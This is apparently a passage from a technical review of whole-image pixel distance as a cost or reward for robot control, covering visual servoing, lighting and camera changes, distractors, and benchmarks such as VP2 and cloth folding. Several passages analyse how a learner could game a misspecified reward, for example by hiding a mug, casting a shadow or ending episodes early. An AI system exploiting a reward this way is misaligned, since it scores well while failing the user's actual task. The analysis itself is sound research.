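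This is a derivative-based method of the kind that Wakin and colleagues warn about. It predicts the change in brightness from the slope at one pixel, and the prediction holds only while the image shifts by less than the width of an edge. Repeated patterns add false targets. Suppose a pattern 16 pixels long has bright stripes that are two pixels wide and start every four pixels, with the contrast of 0.5 used above. When the pattern is shifted by two pixels, the squared difference is 4 per row of pixels. When it is shifted by four, most stripes line up with the wrong neighbours and the difference drops to 1, so a controller that starts there has to increase the difference before it can reach the true match.

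Direct visual servoing, which compares pixel intensities, is very accurate close to the target. In *Photometric visual servoing* (2011), Collewet and Marchand report smaller positioning errors than a classical system that relied on geometric features. In *Visual Servoing from Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Bateux, Marchand and colleagues write that the main drawback of direct methods is their small region of convergence, meaning that they reach the target reliably only from nearby starting positions. Mithun and colleagues add that the current and target images must overlap substantially.

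The size of the region depends on the scene. *DFVS* (Harish, Pandya and colleagues, 2020) tested photometric servoing in ten simulated indoor scenes, with the true depth of every point supplied. The camera started between 1.15 and 2.54 metres from its target and 16 to 36 degrees off. Photometric servoing converged in 2 of the 10 scenes, ending 6 and 12 centimetres from the target. In both, the camera started a little over 1.4 metres away. It failed in another scene where the camera started 1.15 metres away, so distance alone doesn't predict success. Both scenes where it worked had many distinctive objects in view, and it failed in every scene with little texture. In one of the hardest scenes, the camera started 1.94 metres from its target and finished 2.36 metres away.

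Chen, Meng and Liu (2023) report more favorable results in *Direct Visual Servoing Based on Discrete Orthogonal Moments*. They ran their own implementation of the plain pixel method on three simulated cases. Without noise, it reached the target in all three, including one where a large part of the target view was missing from the first image. But it was slow, taking 1,590 iterations in the first case, where their own method took 137. With noise added to the images, it stopped near the target but visibly misaligned every time. Three cases chosen by the developers of a rival method aren't enough to establish how often pixel servoing works, but they do show that it can succeed from a large displacement when the images are clean.

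### Wider regions of convergence

Chen and colleagues based their method on the trade-off between reach and precision. It multiplies the image by each of a set of smooth patterns and sums each product to get a short list of numbers called moments. Low-order patterns vary slowly and capture the image's coarse layout, as blurring does, while higher orders add detail. The method starts at order 4, with 15 moments for the whole image, and increases to order 8, with 45, as the pixel difference falls. With all orders included, it becomes plain pixel servoing.

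In plots of the cost around a target, the cost slopes towards the target over the widest area at the lowest orders, while convergence near the target is fastest at the highest. In a test with noisy images, the method completed the task at every order tested from 3 to 15, and lower orders were faster but less accurate. If the order was too high, the camera could get stuck in a local minimum. On a physical arm in a cluttered scene, the method corrected an offset of about 39 centimetres to within a millimetre, though it ran at only about 2 updates per second.

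Another approach spreads each pixel into a smooth hump and compares the sums of the humps. Mithun and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which used Gaussian humps, required tuning their width by experiment. They instead used humps based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, and set the spread from the pixel's brightness. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the Gaussian version succeeded in two of the three noise-free cases when its width parameter started at 10 or 16, but in none when it started at 60. Blurring widens the region of convergence on average, but in the case where much of the target view was missing at the start, none of the three settings reached the target, while plain pixels did.

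Harish and colleagues replace differences in brightness with optical flow, a network's estimate of how far each point has moved between the current image and the target image. This error doesn't plateau, because a point 40 pixels from its place has twice the error of a point 20 pixels away. They feed it, together with an estimate of depth, into the same kind of control law. All three versions of the method, which differ in where the depth comes from, converged in all ten scenes and stopped within about 4 centimetres of the target. In one scene, though, all three ended more than 8 degrees off in rotation. In a test with larger rotations, of 20 degrees about two axes and 40 about the third, the method converged in about 90% of runs at distances of up to 4 metres.

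Optical flow has to find the right match for each point, and a wrong match gives a wrong direction. Using flow therefore replaces the flat-cost problem with a registration problem.

### Light and occlusion

The photometric control law assumes that a point on an object keeps its brightness while the camera moves. This assumption fails for shiny surfaces, where highlights move with the viewpoint. Collewet and Marchand (2009) replaced it with a model of how light reflects from a surface, and tested the model on shiny objects. The model accounts for brightness changes caused by the camera's own motion, but it can't predict someone switching on a lamp.

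A small patch of occlusion changes the controller's result only slightly, because the controller fits six numbers to thousands of pixels. Chen and colleagues say that direct methods position accurately under partial occlusion. But a change in lighting affects nearly every pixel. When they changed the lighting four times during a run on the physical arm, each change disturbed the camera's motion, but it still converged. They tested only their moment-based method this way, so the test does not measure how well plain pixels work.

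In a harder test, Bateux and colleagues trained a network to estimate the camera's pose relative to the target directly from an image. For each scene, they rendered 11,000 views of one photograph from virtual cameras, with artificial lighting changes and random patches pasted over the view. In normal conditions, the robot started 24 centimetres off along one axis and 43 degrees off about another, and finished less than a millimetre from the target.

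They then repeated the run while varying three lamps independently and adding, moving and removing objects. Twice, a hand briefly covered most of the scene. The positioning error peaked at 10 centimetres and fell below a millimetre again once conditions returned to normal. The researchers also recorded the sum of squared pixel differences throughout, although the controller didn't use it. It fluctuated more than the network's pose estimates and spiked when the hand covered the scene. Each network works only for the flat scene in its photograph, so a new scene requires new training.

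## Lighting, background, distractors and camera position

A user photographs the finished scene once, and the robot may work toward that photograph for weeks. During that time the sunlight changes, someone leaves a mug on the table and someone bumps the camera's tripod. Pixel distance includes these differences, which the robot didn't cause, along with the ones it can correct. A visual servoing controller can use the whole image and often works despite such changes, but a robot placing a 4×4-pixel object has only 32 pixels to guide it.

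The figures for the small scene in this section are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that a change in lighting adds the same amount of brightness to everything the light falls on. Real lamps scale brightness instead, so a pale table brightens more than a dark arm.

### A difference that stays the same

Suppose the user took the goal image in the evening and the whole scene is now brighter by 0.05. Even with the arm and the object exactly in place, every pixel is off by 0.05, which adds 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24 to $S$. With the object out of place, $S$ is 18.24, so the gap between the two states is still 8. Because this fixed difference adds the same amount to every state, a planner that minimises $S$ picks the same actions as it did in the evening.

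The Euclidean distance $R$ also ranks single images in the same order as before, but the gap between them is smaller. Placing the object now lowers $R$ by √18.24 − √10.24 = 1.07, compared with 2.83 when the lighting matches.

| Change in brightness | Added to $S$ | Gain in $S$ from placing the object | Gain in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 0.02 | 1.64 | 8 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 10.24 | 8 | 1.07 |
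| 0.1 | 40.96 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 163.84 | 8 | 0.31 |

The square root also becomes less steep near the goal. When the scene is 0.05 brighter, the first pixel of offset raises $R$ by 0.30 instead of 1.41.

The smaller gain matters when an algorithm weighs the reward against something else, such as the bonus for random behaviour in Singh and colleagues' system. If the reward is $-R$, then in the brighter room a bonus tuned for the evening counts for 2.6 times as much relative to the gain from placing the object.

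A fixed difference can also change how $R$ ranks whole trajectories. The first section compared a trajectory with $S$ = 8 and 8 to one with $S$ = 0 and 18, and summing $R$ favoured the second. If the room is brighter by 0.1, the distances sum to 13.99 for the first trajectory and 14.08 for the second, so summing $R$ favours the first.

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compares images of the same houses under old and new lighting. The new lighting shifted the images by 5.6 gray levels on average, ranging from 3.0 to 8.1 across houses. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 5.6 levels is a brightness change of 0.022. In the small scene, that would add at least 2.0 to $S$ and cut the gain in $R$ to at most 1.75. The worked example's brightness change of 0.05 is almost 13 gray levels, more than any of these houses showed.

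### Light that interacts with what is in view

The added cost stays fixed only while the scene's total brightness does. Let $J_p$ be the brightness that pixel $p$ would have now under the goal image's light, and $b$ the change in brightness, so that the camera records $J_p+b$. Expanding the square gives

$$S=\sum_p (J_p-G_p)^2+2b\sum_p (J_p-G_p)+Nb^2$$

The first term is the pixel distance in matching light, the middle (cross) term is $2b$ times the difference in total brightness between the two scenes, and the last is the constant 10.24. Sliding the object across the table leaves the total brightness unchanged, so in the example above the cross term is zero and only the other two terms remain.

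If the goal image shows no arm, a change in lighting alters how much a dark arm in view adds to the squared distance. Suppose the arm covers 400 pixels and is darker than the table by 0.5. Under the goal image's lighting, it adds 400 × 0.5² = 100. It also lowers the total brightness by 200, so if the room is brighter by $b$ = 0.05, the cross term is 2 × 0.05 × (−200) = −20 and the arm adds only 80. If the room is darker by 0.05, the arm adds 120. For a pale arm on a dark table, the effects are reversed.

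Different lighting can change which policy is best. With no arm in the goal image, the ten-step push had a total penalty of 1,033 in matching light, against 800 for leaving the object alone. If the room is brighter by 0.07, each step of the push adds 80 instead of 108, not counting a constant added to both policies, and the push totals 765, so the robot should now push even though the task is the same.

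Faint items are even more sensitive. An item that is visible now but absent from the goal image, with area $A$ and signed contrast $c$ (negative if it is darker than the table), adds

$$A(c^2+2bc)$$

This is negative whenever $b$ and $c$ have opposite signs and $|b| > |c|/2$. The arm's shadow, which darkens 400 pixels by 0.1, adds 4 to the pixel distance in matching light. It leaves the distance unchanged when the room is 0.05 brighter and lowers it by 4 when the room is 0.1 brighter. A planner could then get half the reward for placing the object by casting a shadow on the table.

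Subtracting each image's average brightness before comparing the images removes both the constant and the cross term. The arm then adds about 90 to the distance in any uniform light. For colour images, the program has to subtract the average of each channel separately, because a change of light can also change the tint. In one of the houses in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, a new sky shifted red by 17.5 gray levels and blue by only 2.9.

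Subtracting the average doesn't correct for uneven light, which can change which state scores best. Suppose the object is brighter than the table by only 0.1, and someone standing near the window darkens a 4×4 patch of table by 0.2. With the object in its goal position, the dark patch adds 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 to the squared distance. If the robot puts the object in the patch instead, the object makes up half of the missing brightness, so the patch adds only 0.16. The empty goal position adds another 0.16, for a total of 0.32. The best-scoring state now has the object in the wrong place. This happens whenever the shadow darkens the table by more than the brightness difference between the object and the table, so it affects faint objects first.

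### Distractors and objects that look different

A distractor that the robot can't affect adds the same amount to the squared pixel distance in every state, as a fixed difference in light does. If someone leaves a mug on the table after the goal photograph is taken, and the mug covers 8×8 pixels with a contrast of 0.5, it adds 64 × 0.25 = 16. But a robot arm can usually reach a mug. Pushing it out of view or covering it with a book the same shade as the table lowers the squared distance by 16, twice as much as placing the object does, though the user asked for neither.

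The opposite case, a mug that is in the goal image but has since gone, is worse. If the mug's contrast was 0.8, the bare table in its place adds 40.96, which is also the total when the object is in its correct position. If the robot puts the object where the mug used to be, the object covers 16 of the mismatched pixels and the total falls to 36.16, even though the object's own goal position is now empty. The best-scoring state therefore has the object in the mug's place. This happens whenever the missing item contrasts more strongly with the table than the object does.

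The object itself may also have changed. A user might photograph a white puck on a grey table and then give the robot a black one. While the black puck is away from the goal position, the mismatch is 8, as usual. When it reaches the goal position, 16 pixels are each off by 1.0 and the mismatch rises to 16. The robot therefore gets less reward for moving the puck to the goal than for keeping it away.

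Distractors that change on their own, such as a pet or a television, make the reward noisy. If something as large as the mug keeps entering and leaving the view, the cost jumps by 16 regardless of what the robot does, and the learner has to average over many steps to find the 8 that depends on the object. A planner has less trouble if its video-prediction model forecasts the distractor the same way for every action sequence, because the jump then cancels when the planner compares the sequences.

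### A camera that has moved

Small camera movements raise $S$ sharply because they displace every edge in the image. Suppose one side of the table now appears as a vertical edge running the full 64-pixel height of the image, with a contrast of 0.5 between table and floor. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, 64 pixels are each wrong by 0.5 and $S$ rises by 64 × 0.25 = 16, twice as much as for a completely misplaced object. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 64 pixels wide, a camera rotation of about one degree causes this shift.

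The tabletop's edge adds 16 to the pixel distance whatever the robot does. The arm and the object have also shifted in the image, but the robot can move them to compensate. The table gives the pixel distance for three states after a one-pixel shift, with the arm parallel to the edge.

| State | Table edge | Arm | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and object in the correct places on the table | 16 | 20 | 2 | 38 |
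| Arm and object one pixel off on the table | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Arm one pixel off, object never moved | 16 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

The state with the best score has both the arm and the object in the wrong place, because that is where the old photograph now shows them. The robot also scores better by matching the arm and ignoring the object (24) than by completing the task correctly (38; lower is better).

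The size of the error depends on how much of the table the camera sees. If the image spans one metre, a pixel is about 1.6 centimetres, and a four-pixel shift puts the object more than 6 centimetres from where the user wanted it. That would fail the 5-centimetre tolerance that Hu and colleagues used for their pushing tests. A more accurate planner would not fix this, because it would reach the same wrong position more reliably.

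When the camera moves sideways rather than only turning, nearby points shift more in the image than distant ones. The arm is above the table and closer to the camera, so the arm and the object are off by different amounts when they match their old images. Tilting the camera or moving it closer also changes shapes and sizes, so no arrangement matches the goal image exactly. Specifying the goal as image coordinates for a point on the object has the same problem, because those coordinates also refer to the old view.

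### Success thresholds and stored rewards

In the small scene, a fixed success threshold of $S$ < 4 accepts an object less than two pixels from its goal position. If the room is brighter by 0.05, $S$ is at least 10.24, so even a perfectly placed object does not count as a success. Raising the threshold to 12 fixes this, but then a completely misplaced object in the original evening light has $S$ = 8 and counts as a success.

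A single threshold must be above $Nb^2$ to accept a correct placement in the changed light, and at most 8 to reject a wrong one in the original light. Both conditions can hold only if the brightness changes by less than 0.044, or about 11 gray levels. For an object with a contrast of 0.1, the limit is about 2 gray levels, which is less than the smallest lighting change in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*. A single threshold also fails after a one-pixel camera shift, because the table edge alone adds 16, which is more than 8.

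Measuring progress relative to the start of the episode works for a uniform change in light and for clutter that nobody touches. The distance falls by 8 when the robot places the object, whether it starts at 8 or at 18.24, so the program can test for a fall of about 6. This fails if the robot can get the same fall by removing a mug, and it doesn't correct for a moved camera.

Stored rewards have a similar problem. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually saves past steps and trains on them many times. If all of them share one goal image, a daytime step with everything in place has a reward of −10.24, while an evening step with the object misplaced has −8, so the worse state gets the better reward. The learner also sees the images, so it can in principle tell day from evening and learn separate values for each. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant lighting penalty adds up to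 −1,024 over an endless episode, more than the 800 that depends on the object. Much of what the network has to fit is therefore an offset that no action can change. If the robot can end an episode early, for example by leaving its permitted workspace, the penalty also encourages it to do so, because every extra daytime step has a reward of −10.24 or lower.

Hindsight relabelling hides the problem during training because a step and its new goal come from the same episode, so they share the same light, clutter and camera position. The learner trains on these matched pairs, but the user then gives it a goal photograph from another day. Relabelling with goals from other episodes includes the mismatch in training, but it brings back the inconsistent rewards.

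### Experiments that vary the scene

Xie and colleagues' navigation test is the most direct evidence on whole-image pixel distance as a reward in changing scenes. The agent moved through a simulated 3D room with a first-person view and had to reach a particular object among distractors. The researchers trained a policy for 50,000 steps on each of three rewards. A trial succeeded if a person judged that the target had appeared in the lower third of the agent's view. Over 45 trials, the success rate was 33.0% with pixel distance, 44.0% with distance between autoencoder features, and 77.8% with their learned success classifier. The camera moves with the agent, so the whole background changes at every step. The study had no version without distractors, so we can't separate their effect from the camera's.

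On the physical arm, the classifier failed most often because of unfamiliar distractor objects, even though about a third of its training images contained distractors. Distractors can therefore still cause errors when a learned score replaces pixel distance.

Pixel distance does better if the program first converts the goal image to the robot's current view. In *Imitation from Observation*, Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017) used demonstration videos that differed from the robot's scene in viewpoint, colours or surrounding objects. They trained a network to translate a demonstration frame into the robot's view, given the first image from the robot's camera. The reward mainly compared the network's internal features of the translated and current images, with a small added term for the squared pixel distance between the current image and the average of the translated images.

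Liu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, varying the colours in reaching, the distractors in pushing, the viewpoint in sweeping and the target position in ball striking. The method learned all four. Two earlier imitation methods had a 0% success rate, and a reward based on features from a network pretrained on photographs led to reasonable progress only on sweeping. Removing either part of the reward made the results worse, so pixel distance was useful once both images showed the same view. The translation model was trained on 894 to 4,500 videos per simulated task, and the new scenes varied within the same range as those videos. They left the pixel term out on the physical robot, so its benefit was shown only in simulation.

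Pixel distance can work better than learned features even when the background changes. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) uses image distance to compare attempts and replan after a failure, rather than as a reward, and counts the replans a robot needs before it succeeds. With randomly altered backgrounds, L2 distance on raw pixels did better than distance on pretrained DINO features in a brick-sliding task and worse in a box-opening task. The paper suggests that DINO features may discard the fine spatial detail needed to slide a brick precisely. Masking out the background made both distances more robust.

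### Embedding rewards in varied scenes

Most experiments that deliberately vary the scene use an embedding distance as the reward. Many of these embeddings come from networks trained to reconstruct pixels, so they have to encode the background and colours as well as the object.

In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated puck a random colour in every episode. Their earlier method, in which the robot practises on goals it generates itself, never improved on its initial random policy in this setting. Some of the generated goals showed a puck of a colour that wasn't on the table, so the robot couldn't reach them. The new method separately encodes the first image of each episode to capture what stays fixed, such as colour, background and brightness. It keeps this encoding unchanged when it generates or relabels a goal,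 so the goal always matches the scene. It performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true positions.

On a physical arm, Nair and colleagues trained with 20 objects and about three hours of data. Because the room's brightness changed over the day, they randomly altered the colours of the training images. The object ended a median of 14.0 centimetres from its goal with the new method and 17.1 with the old one, and 11.5 on objects not in the training data. Each median comes from ten runs with a spread of several centimetres, so the difference on familiar objects could be chance. They also report a "pixel distance" for 40 runs, 56.8 against 93.9, but this is the distance in the image between the hand-labelled centres of the object, not a difference between whole images.

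*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) made similar simulated tasks harder by randomising the lighting and the colours of the table and objects, and by adding distractors. Its method uses a small amount of human labelling to specify which properties the embedding should capture. It learned faster than three methods without such labels, and its advantage grew as the scenes became more complex.

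*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measures how much performance drops in unfamiliar scenes. The researchers trained a simulated arm in three environments with different backgrounds, desk surfaces and object appearances, then tested it in new ones, some with video playing in the background. The baseline was Skew-Fit, which uses the negative distance between embeddings as its reward. The table gives the average final error.

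| Method | Reaching | Door | Pushing | Picking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit trained on a single environment | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.020 |
| Skew-Fit, new environments | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with randomly altered training images, new environments | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| Han and colleagues, new environments | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |

Their own method replays the same actions in each training environment and trains the embedding to give the same result for the same physical state. This closed between half and two thirds of the gap. They also measured how far a state's embedding moves when only the surroundings change. For plain Skew-Fit, the shift was large even in the training environments, where the policy performed well. Good performance in familiar scenes therefore doesn't show that the distance ignores the background. Skew-Fit's reward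 is an unsquared distance, so a fixed shift in the embedding weakens the reward just as a brighter room weakens $R$.

Two other methods in the comparison, designed to discard irrelevant detail, did worse than Skew-Fit on all four tasks even though they received the true distance to the goal as their reward, so a correct reward isn't enough if the policy can't interpret an unfamiliar image.

Moving backgrounds can also make planning harder. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds coloured dots that drift through a maze while a planner steers a point to its goal. A planner using DINO features tended to succeed less often with the dots, because their motion can dominate what its prediction model represents. A version trained to give similar embeddings to states that behave alike remained stable, and changes to the background hardly affected it either. It succeeded in 76% to 80% of trials across three background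 conditions when planning five steps ahead, and in 88% under all three when planning ten steps ahead.

### Errors outside the reward

Scene changes also affect the policy and the prediction model, so they can make a robot fail even with a perfect reward. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) tested policies alone, on simulated tasks that use the simulator's own reward and no goal image. They trained policies in plain scenes and then varied the camera pose, the colours or the background, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

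The best policies lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2, which lets the camera swing and roll by up to 18 degrees and sit between 10% closer and 30% farther away. Colour changes halved the score only at 0.6, where each colour channel of every body could shift by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar background halved it when blended in at a weight below 0.1. A policy network can therefore tolerate colour changes much larger than the 0.044 brightness shift that makes a fixed threshold fail in the small scene. Training on varied scenes helped with cameras and backgrounds but hardly at all with colours. Stone and colleagues also found that combining the three kinds of change lowered scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

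Prediction models that learn by reconstructing images have the same weakness as pixel distance, because their training loss also counts every pixel. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer, an algorithm that learns such a model and trains a policy on its predictions, on a simulated running task at three network sizes. With a plain background, size made little difference. With a complex background, performance on the same task was much worse and improved with each increase in size, which suggests that the background was using up the network's capacity. In another task, where a robot moves a blue block among other objects, the model reconstructed a yellow distractor in place of the blue target. A planner using that model would score predictions of the wrong object, whatever cost function it used.

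*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that infer the actions between frames of unlabelled video by training to minimise the squared pixel error of the predicted frame. With background videos, camera shake and random colours added to four simulated movement tasks, the resulting policies fell from 24% to 8% of the return achieved by the expert that recorded the data. Masking the loss to count only the agent's own pixels raised the results to 51% in plain scenes and 38% in the varied ones. In ten robot-arm tasks where only the background changed, the success rate relative to the expert fell from 85% to 64% with the full-image loss and stayed at 83% to 84% with the masked one. A mask removes the background but not changes in the agent's colour or the camera's position, which may be why the return still dropped in the first set of tasks.

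## Tasks on which whole-image pixel distance works

Some tasks suit pixel distance well. To see which ones, split the sum of squared errors according to what each pixel shows:

$$S=S_{\text{task}}+S_{\text{arm}}+S_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $S_{\text{task}}$ comes from the material that the user wants moved, $S_{\text{arm}}$ from the robot and $S_{\text{rest}}$ from everything else. The total ranks states correctly if $S_{\text{task}}$ falls steadily as the task advances and the other two parts change by less than it does. Four conditions together make this likely:

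- The camera and the light stay fixed, which keeps $S_{\text{rest}}$ constant.
- The arm is out of view or small, which keeps $S_{\text{arm}}$ low.
- The material fills much of the image, so a little progress changes $S_{\text{task}}$ noticeably.
- The material overlaps its goal position at the start, so $S_{\text{task}}$ isn't on the plateau.

### Smoothing and folding cloth

A cloth spread out under a fixed camera meets all four conditions. In *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation*, Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2020) used a surgical robot to smooth and fold fabric. An overhead camera recorded 56×56 images with three colour channels and a depth channel, which gives the distance from the camera to each point. The planner sampled sequences of five pulls and scored each sequence by the Euclidean distance between the last predicted image and the goal image, over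 all four channels. Before computing the distance, the program cropped seven pixels from each side to remove a dark border. They say they chose this distance because it worked well in practice on their tasks, and they name learned costs as future work.

In each action, the arm grasps a point on the cloth, lifts it, drags it and lets go. The cloth settles before the next image, so the arm doesn't need to be in any image that the planner scores. Planning five such actions ahead also covers far more of a task than Finn and Levine's planner could.

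In smoothing, the goal image shows the cloth lying flat over its whole base. Let the base take up $A$ pixels, let $c$ be its contrast with the cloth, and let $\kappa$ be the fraction that the cloth covers now. Ignoring any cloth that hangs over the edge and any difference in shade between its two sides, each uncovered pixel adds $c^2$, so

$$S_{\text{task}}=Ac^2(1-\kappa)$$

$S$ falls linearly as coverage increases, with no plateau. If the base filled the 42×42 pixels left after cropping and the contrast were 0.5, each extra percentage point of coverage would lower $S$ by 4.4. That is more than half of what the 4×4 object in the small scene adds to $S$ when it is entirely out of place.

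Hoque and colleagues tested the planner with the cloth starting at three levels of crumpling. They compared it with an imitation policy trained on demonstrations from a demonstrator that knew the true position of every point on the cloth. The table gives the average percentage of the base covered at the end.

| Coverage at the start (simulation) | Planner, simulation | Imitation, simulation | Planner, physical robot | Imitation, physical robot |
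|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| 57.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| 41.1 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 75.6 | 75.2 |

The planner matched an imitation-learning specialist without any demonstrations, although it took more pulls (8.3 versus 3.3 from the easiest starts). From the hardest starts, both methods lost more than 13 points on the physical robot, so the pixel cost probably did not cause that drop. The physical results come from only five trials per row for the planner and ten for imitation.

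For folding, they kept the same prediction model and mainly changed the goal image, which now showed the cloth folded into a triangle. Getting there takes at least three pulls, and the cost has to reward the first one. Pulling a corner part of the way uncovers a triangle of table, which already matches the goal image. It also lays an equal triangle of the cloth's underside on a part that has to be bare in the end. If each triangle has area $a$, and the top and underside have contrasts $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the table, the cost changes by

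$$a(c_2^2-2c_1^2)$$

It therefore falls unless the underside stands out from the table more than about 1.4 times as strongly as the top does.

The planner folded the cloth in 10 of 20 simulated trials when the cost function used colour alone, in none of 20 when it used depth alone, and in 18 of 20 when it used both. Hoque and colleagues judged the folds by eye, and their judgement roughly matched a fixed threshold on the distance, so the distance also worked as a test of success in this unchanging scene. With a goal image of two overlapping folds, the planner succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. In many of the failures, the robot just missed a corner that the model had predicted it would catch, so the error was in the prediction rather than the cost function.

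On the physical robot, four folding attempts moved the cloth the right way but produced no clean fold. The same actions folded the cloth reasonably well in the simulator, so Hoque and colleagues blamed the difference between simulated and real cloth and the robot's imprecise grasping. *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Physical Sequential Fabric Manipulation* reports 9 successful physical folds in 10 trials and attributes them to new training data that included more pulls at the corners. A later section covers Xie and colleagues' simulated task with rope, another deformable material.

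### Pushing objects with the arm in view

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, built VP2, a simulated benchmark that fixes the planner, the cost and the goal images so that researchers can swap in different prediction models. Four of its 11 task categories use the robosuite simulator, where an arm pushes a cube, a cylinder or a sphere across a table. The cost is the sum of the squared pixel errors between the goal image and each of ten predicted 64×64 frames. The other seven categories use RoboDesk, a simulated desk with buttons, a drawer, a slide and blocks. On these tasks, Tian and colleagues got better results by adding the output of a success classifier trained separately for each task.

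Pixel distance does well on the robosuite pushes, even though they break two of the conditions because the objects are small and the arm is in view. *iVideoGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a planner succeeded in 93.5% of pushes when it used the simulator itself in place of a learned model, so that every prediction was correct. When Hu and colleagues gave a planner true outcomes and a pixel cost, it succeeded in only 16%.

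The goal images probably explain much of this gap. Hu and colleagues' images showed no robot, which rewarded withdrawing the arm. Tian and colleagues took each goal image from a trajectory the robot had carried out, so it shows the arm where the push left it. Suppose that in the small scene the arm starts right behind the object and both should end up ten pixels farther on. The arm's part of the cost starts at 200 and falls by 20 with each pixel the arm moves toward its goal, pushing the object along. The arm's large area therefore gives the planner a direction even while the object's part of the cost is flat. The goal images may not explain the whole difference, because Hu and colleagues also required the object to stop within 1 centimetre of its goal.

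This solution makes goal images harder to produce. Somebody has to perform the task with the robot, or pose the arm as if it had just done so, before taking the picture.

The table shows the success rates that Wu and colleagues list, in percent. SVG′ is an earlier video-prediction model, and iVideoGPT is their own.

| Task | Cost | True simulator | SVG′ | iVideoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing (robosuite) | Pixel error | 93.5 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
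| Blue button | Pixel error and classifier | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Green button | Pixel error and classifier | 96.7 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Red button | Pixel error and classifier | 90.0 | 76.0 | 92.2 |
| Upright block off table | Pixel error and classifier | 90.0 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| Open drawer | Pixel error and classifier | 76.7 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| Open slide | Pixel error and classifier | 71.7 | 57.3 | 16.1 |
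| Flat block off table | Pixel error and classifier | 13.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

In the pushing tasks, wrong predictions lower the two learned models' scores by about 14 points, while the pixel distance and the search together lower scores by about 6. For the flat block, the pixel distance and the search matter more than wrong predictions, since the planner rarely succeeds even with perfect predictions.

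Tian and colleagues also tested whether better-looking predictions lead to better control. They trained two models on pixel error alone, and again with an added loss that rewards images that look realistic to people. They then measured video quality with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares predicted and real videos through a network's features, with lower values being better. The relationship depended on the task:

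- In the pushing tasks, a strong dose of the added loss improved the FVD of a model called FitVid from 30.7 to 24.3, while its success rate fell from 65% to 35%.
- In the slide task, a light dose improved SVG′ from 22.5 to 4.9, and its success rate fell from 58% to 10%.
- In the upright block task, a strong dose improved FitVid from 20.5 to 7.3, and its success rate rose from 50% to 83%.

A sharp video prediction can still be physically wrong. One model predicted that the slide would move on its own, which gives a planner using that model no reason to choose actions that touch the slide.

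The search method matters too. In preliminary tests on the pushes with SVG′, a planner that only followed the derivative of the cost (L-BFGS) succeeded 48% of the time, while one that sampled action sequences and then refined them with derivatives succeeded 87% of the time. This fits Wakin and colleagues' finding that derivatives of pixel differences are unreliable, although some of the gap may come from tuning.

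### Flaws in the benchmark's classifier

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues attribute iVideoGPT's very poor results on the slide task to both their model and the benchmark. At 64×64 pixels, even people struggle to tell whether the gripper is touching the slide's handle, so the model sometimes predicts that a failed attempt will work. The planner makes this worse by choosing the best-looking outcome out of hundreds of samples.

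Wu and colleagues criticize the benchmark's classifier, which supplies most of the score on the RoboDesk tasks. Tian and colleagues trained it on simulator frames, but during planning it has to score frames that a model predicted. Wu and colleagues show examples where it gives high scores to poor-quality predictions that are unlikely to lead to success. They also point out that iVideoGPT beat the true simulator on the red button task. This is weaker evidence, because the margin is only 2.2 points and each RoboDesk task has only about 30 pairs of starting states and goals.

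None of this affects the robosuite pushes, which use no classifier. Pixel error isn't learned from data, so unfamiliar images can't make it unreliable in the same way. A planner can still exploit it through blurred predictions, as described in the section on the plateau.

### Gathering a pile of small pieces

Suh and Tedrake (2020), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight*, had a robot push diced carrots into a marked region of a cutting board. A goal image suits this task poorly, because it would fix a place for every piece when any arrangement inside the region will do. They removed the background so that only the carrots were bright, and used this cost:

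$$V=\frac{\sum_p D_p I_p}{\sum_p I_p}$$

$I_p$ is again the brightness of pixel $p$, and $D_p$ is the distance from that pixel to the nearest point of the target region, which is zero inside the region. $V$ is the average distance of the carrot pixels from the region. It uses every pixel of the image but has no plateau, because it doesn't compare the pixels with a goal image. A small object scores about 20 when it is 20 pixels from the region and about 19 when it is 19 pixels away.

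Removing the background eliminates $S_{\text{arm}}$ and $S_{\text{rest}}$. The planner also needs to look only one push ahead, because as long as a piece lies outside the region, some small push will bring it closer. It tries a fixed grid of pushes rather than following a gradient, because most pushes touch nothing and so give a derivative of zero.

For each of five push lengths, the best prediction model multiplied the 32×32 image by a matrix fitted to 1,000 examples. Its prediction error was 1.86, against 2.06 and 2.54 for two deep networks. The network with an error of 2.06 failed to gather the carrots in simulation. It made mistakes such as predicting that pieces would disappear, which the cost function favors because deleting a distant piece lowers the average distance. On a physical board, the matrix model still worked without retraining, as did a hand-written model that treated each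 pixel as a particle. The other network, which had worked in simulation, failed on the board.

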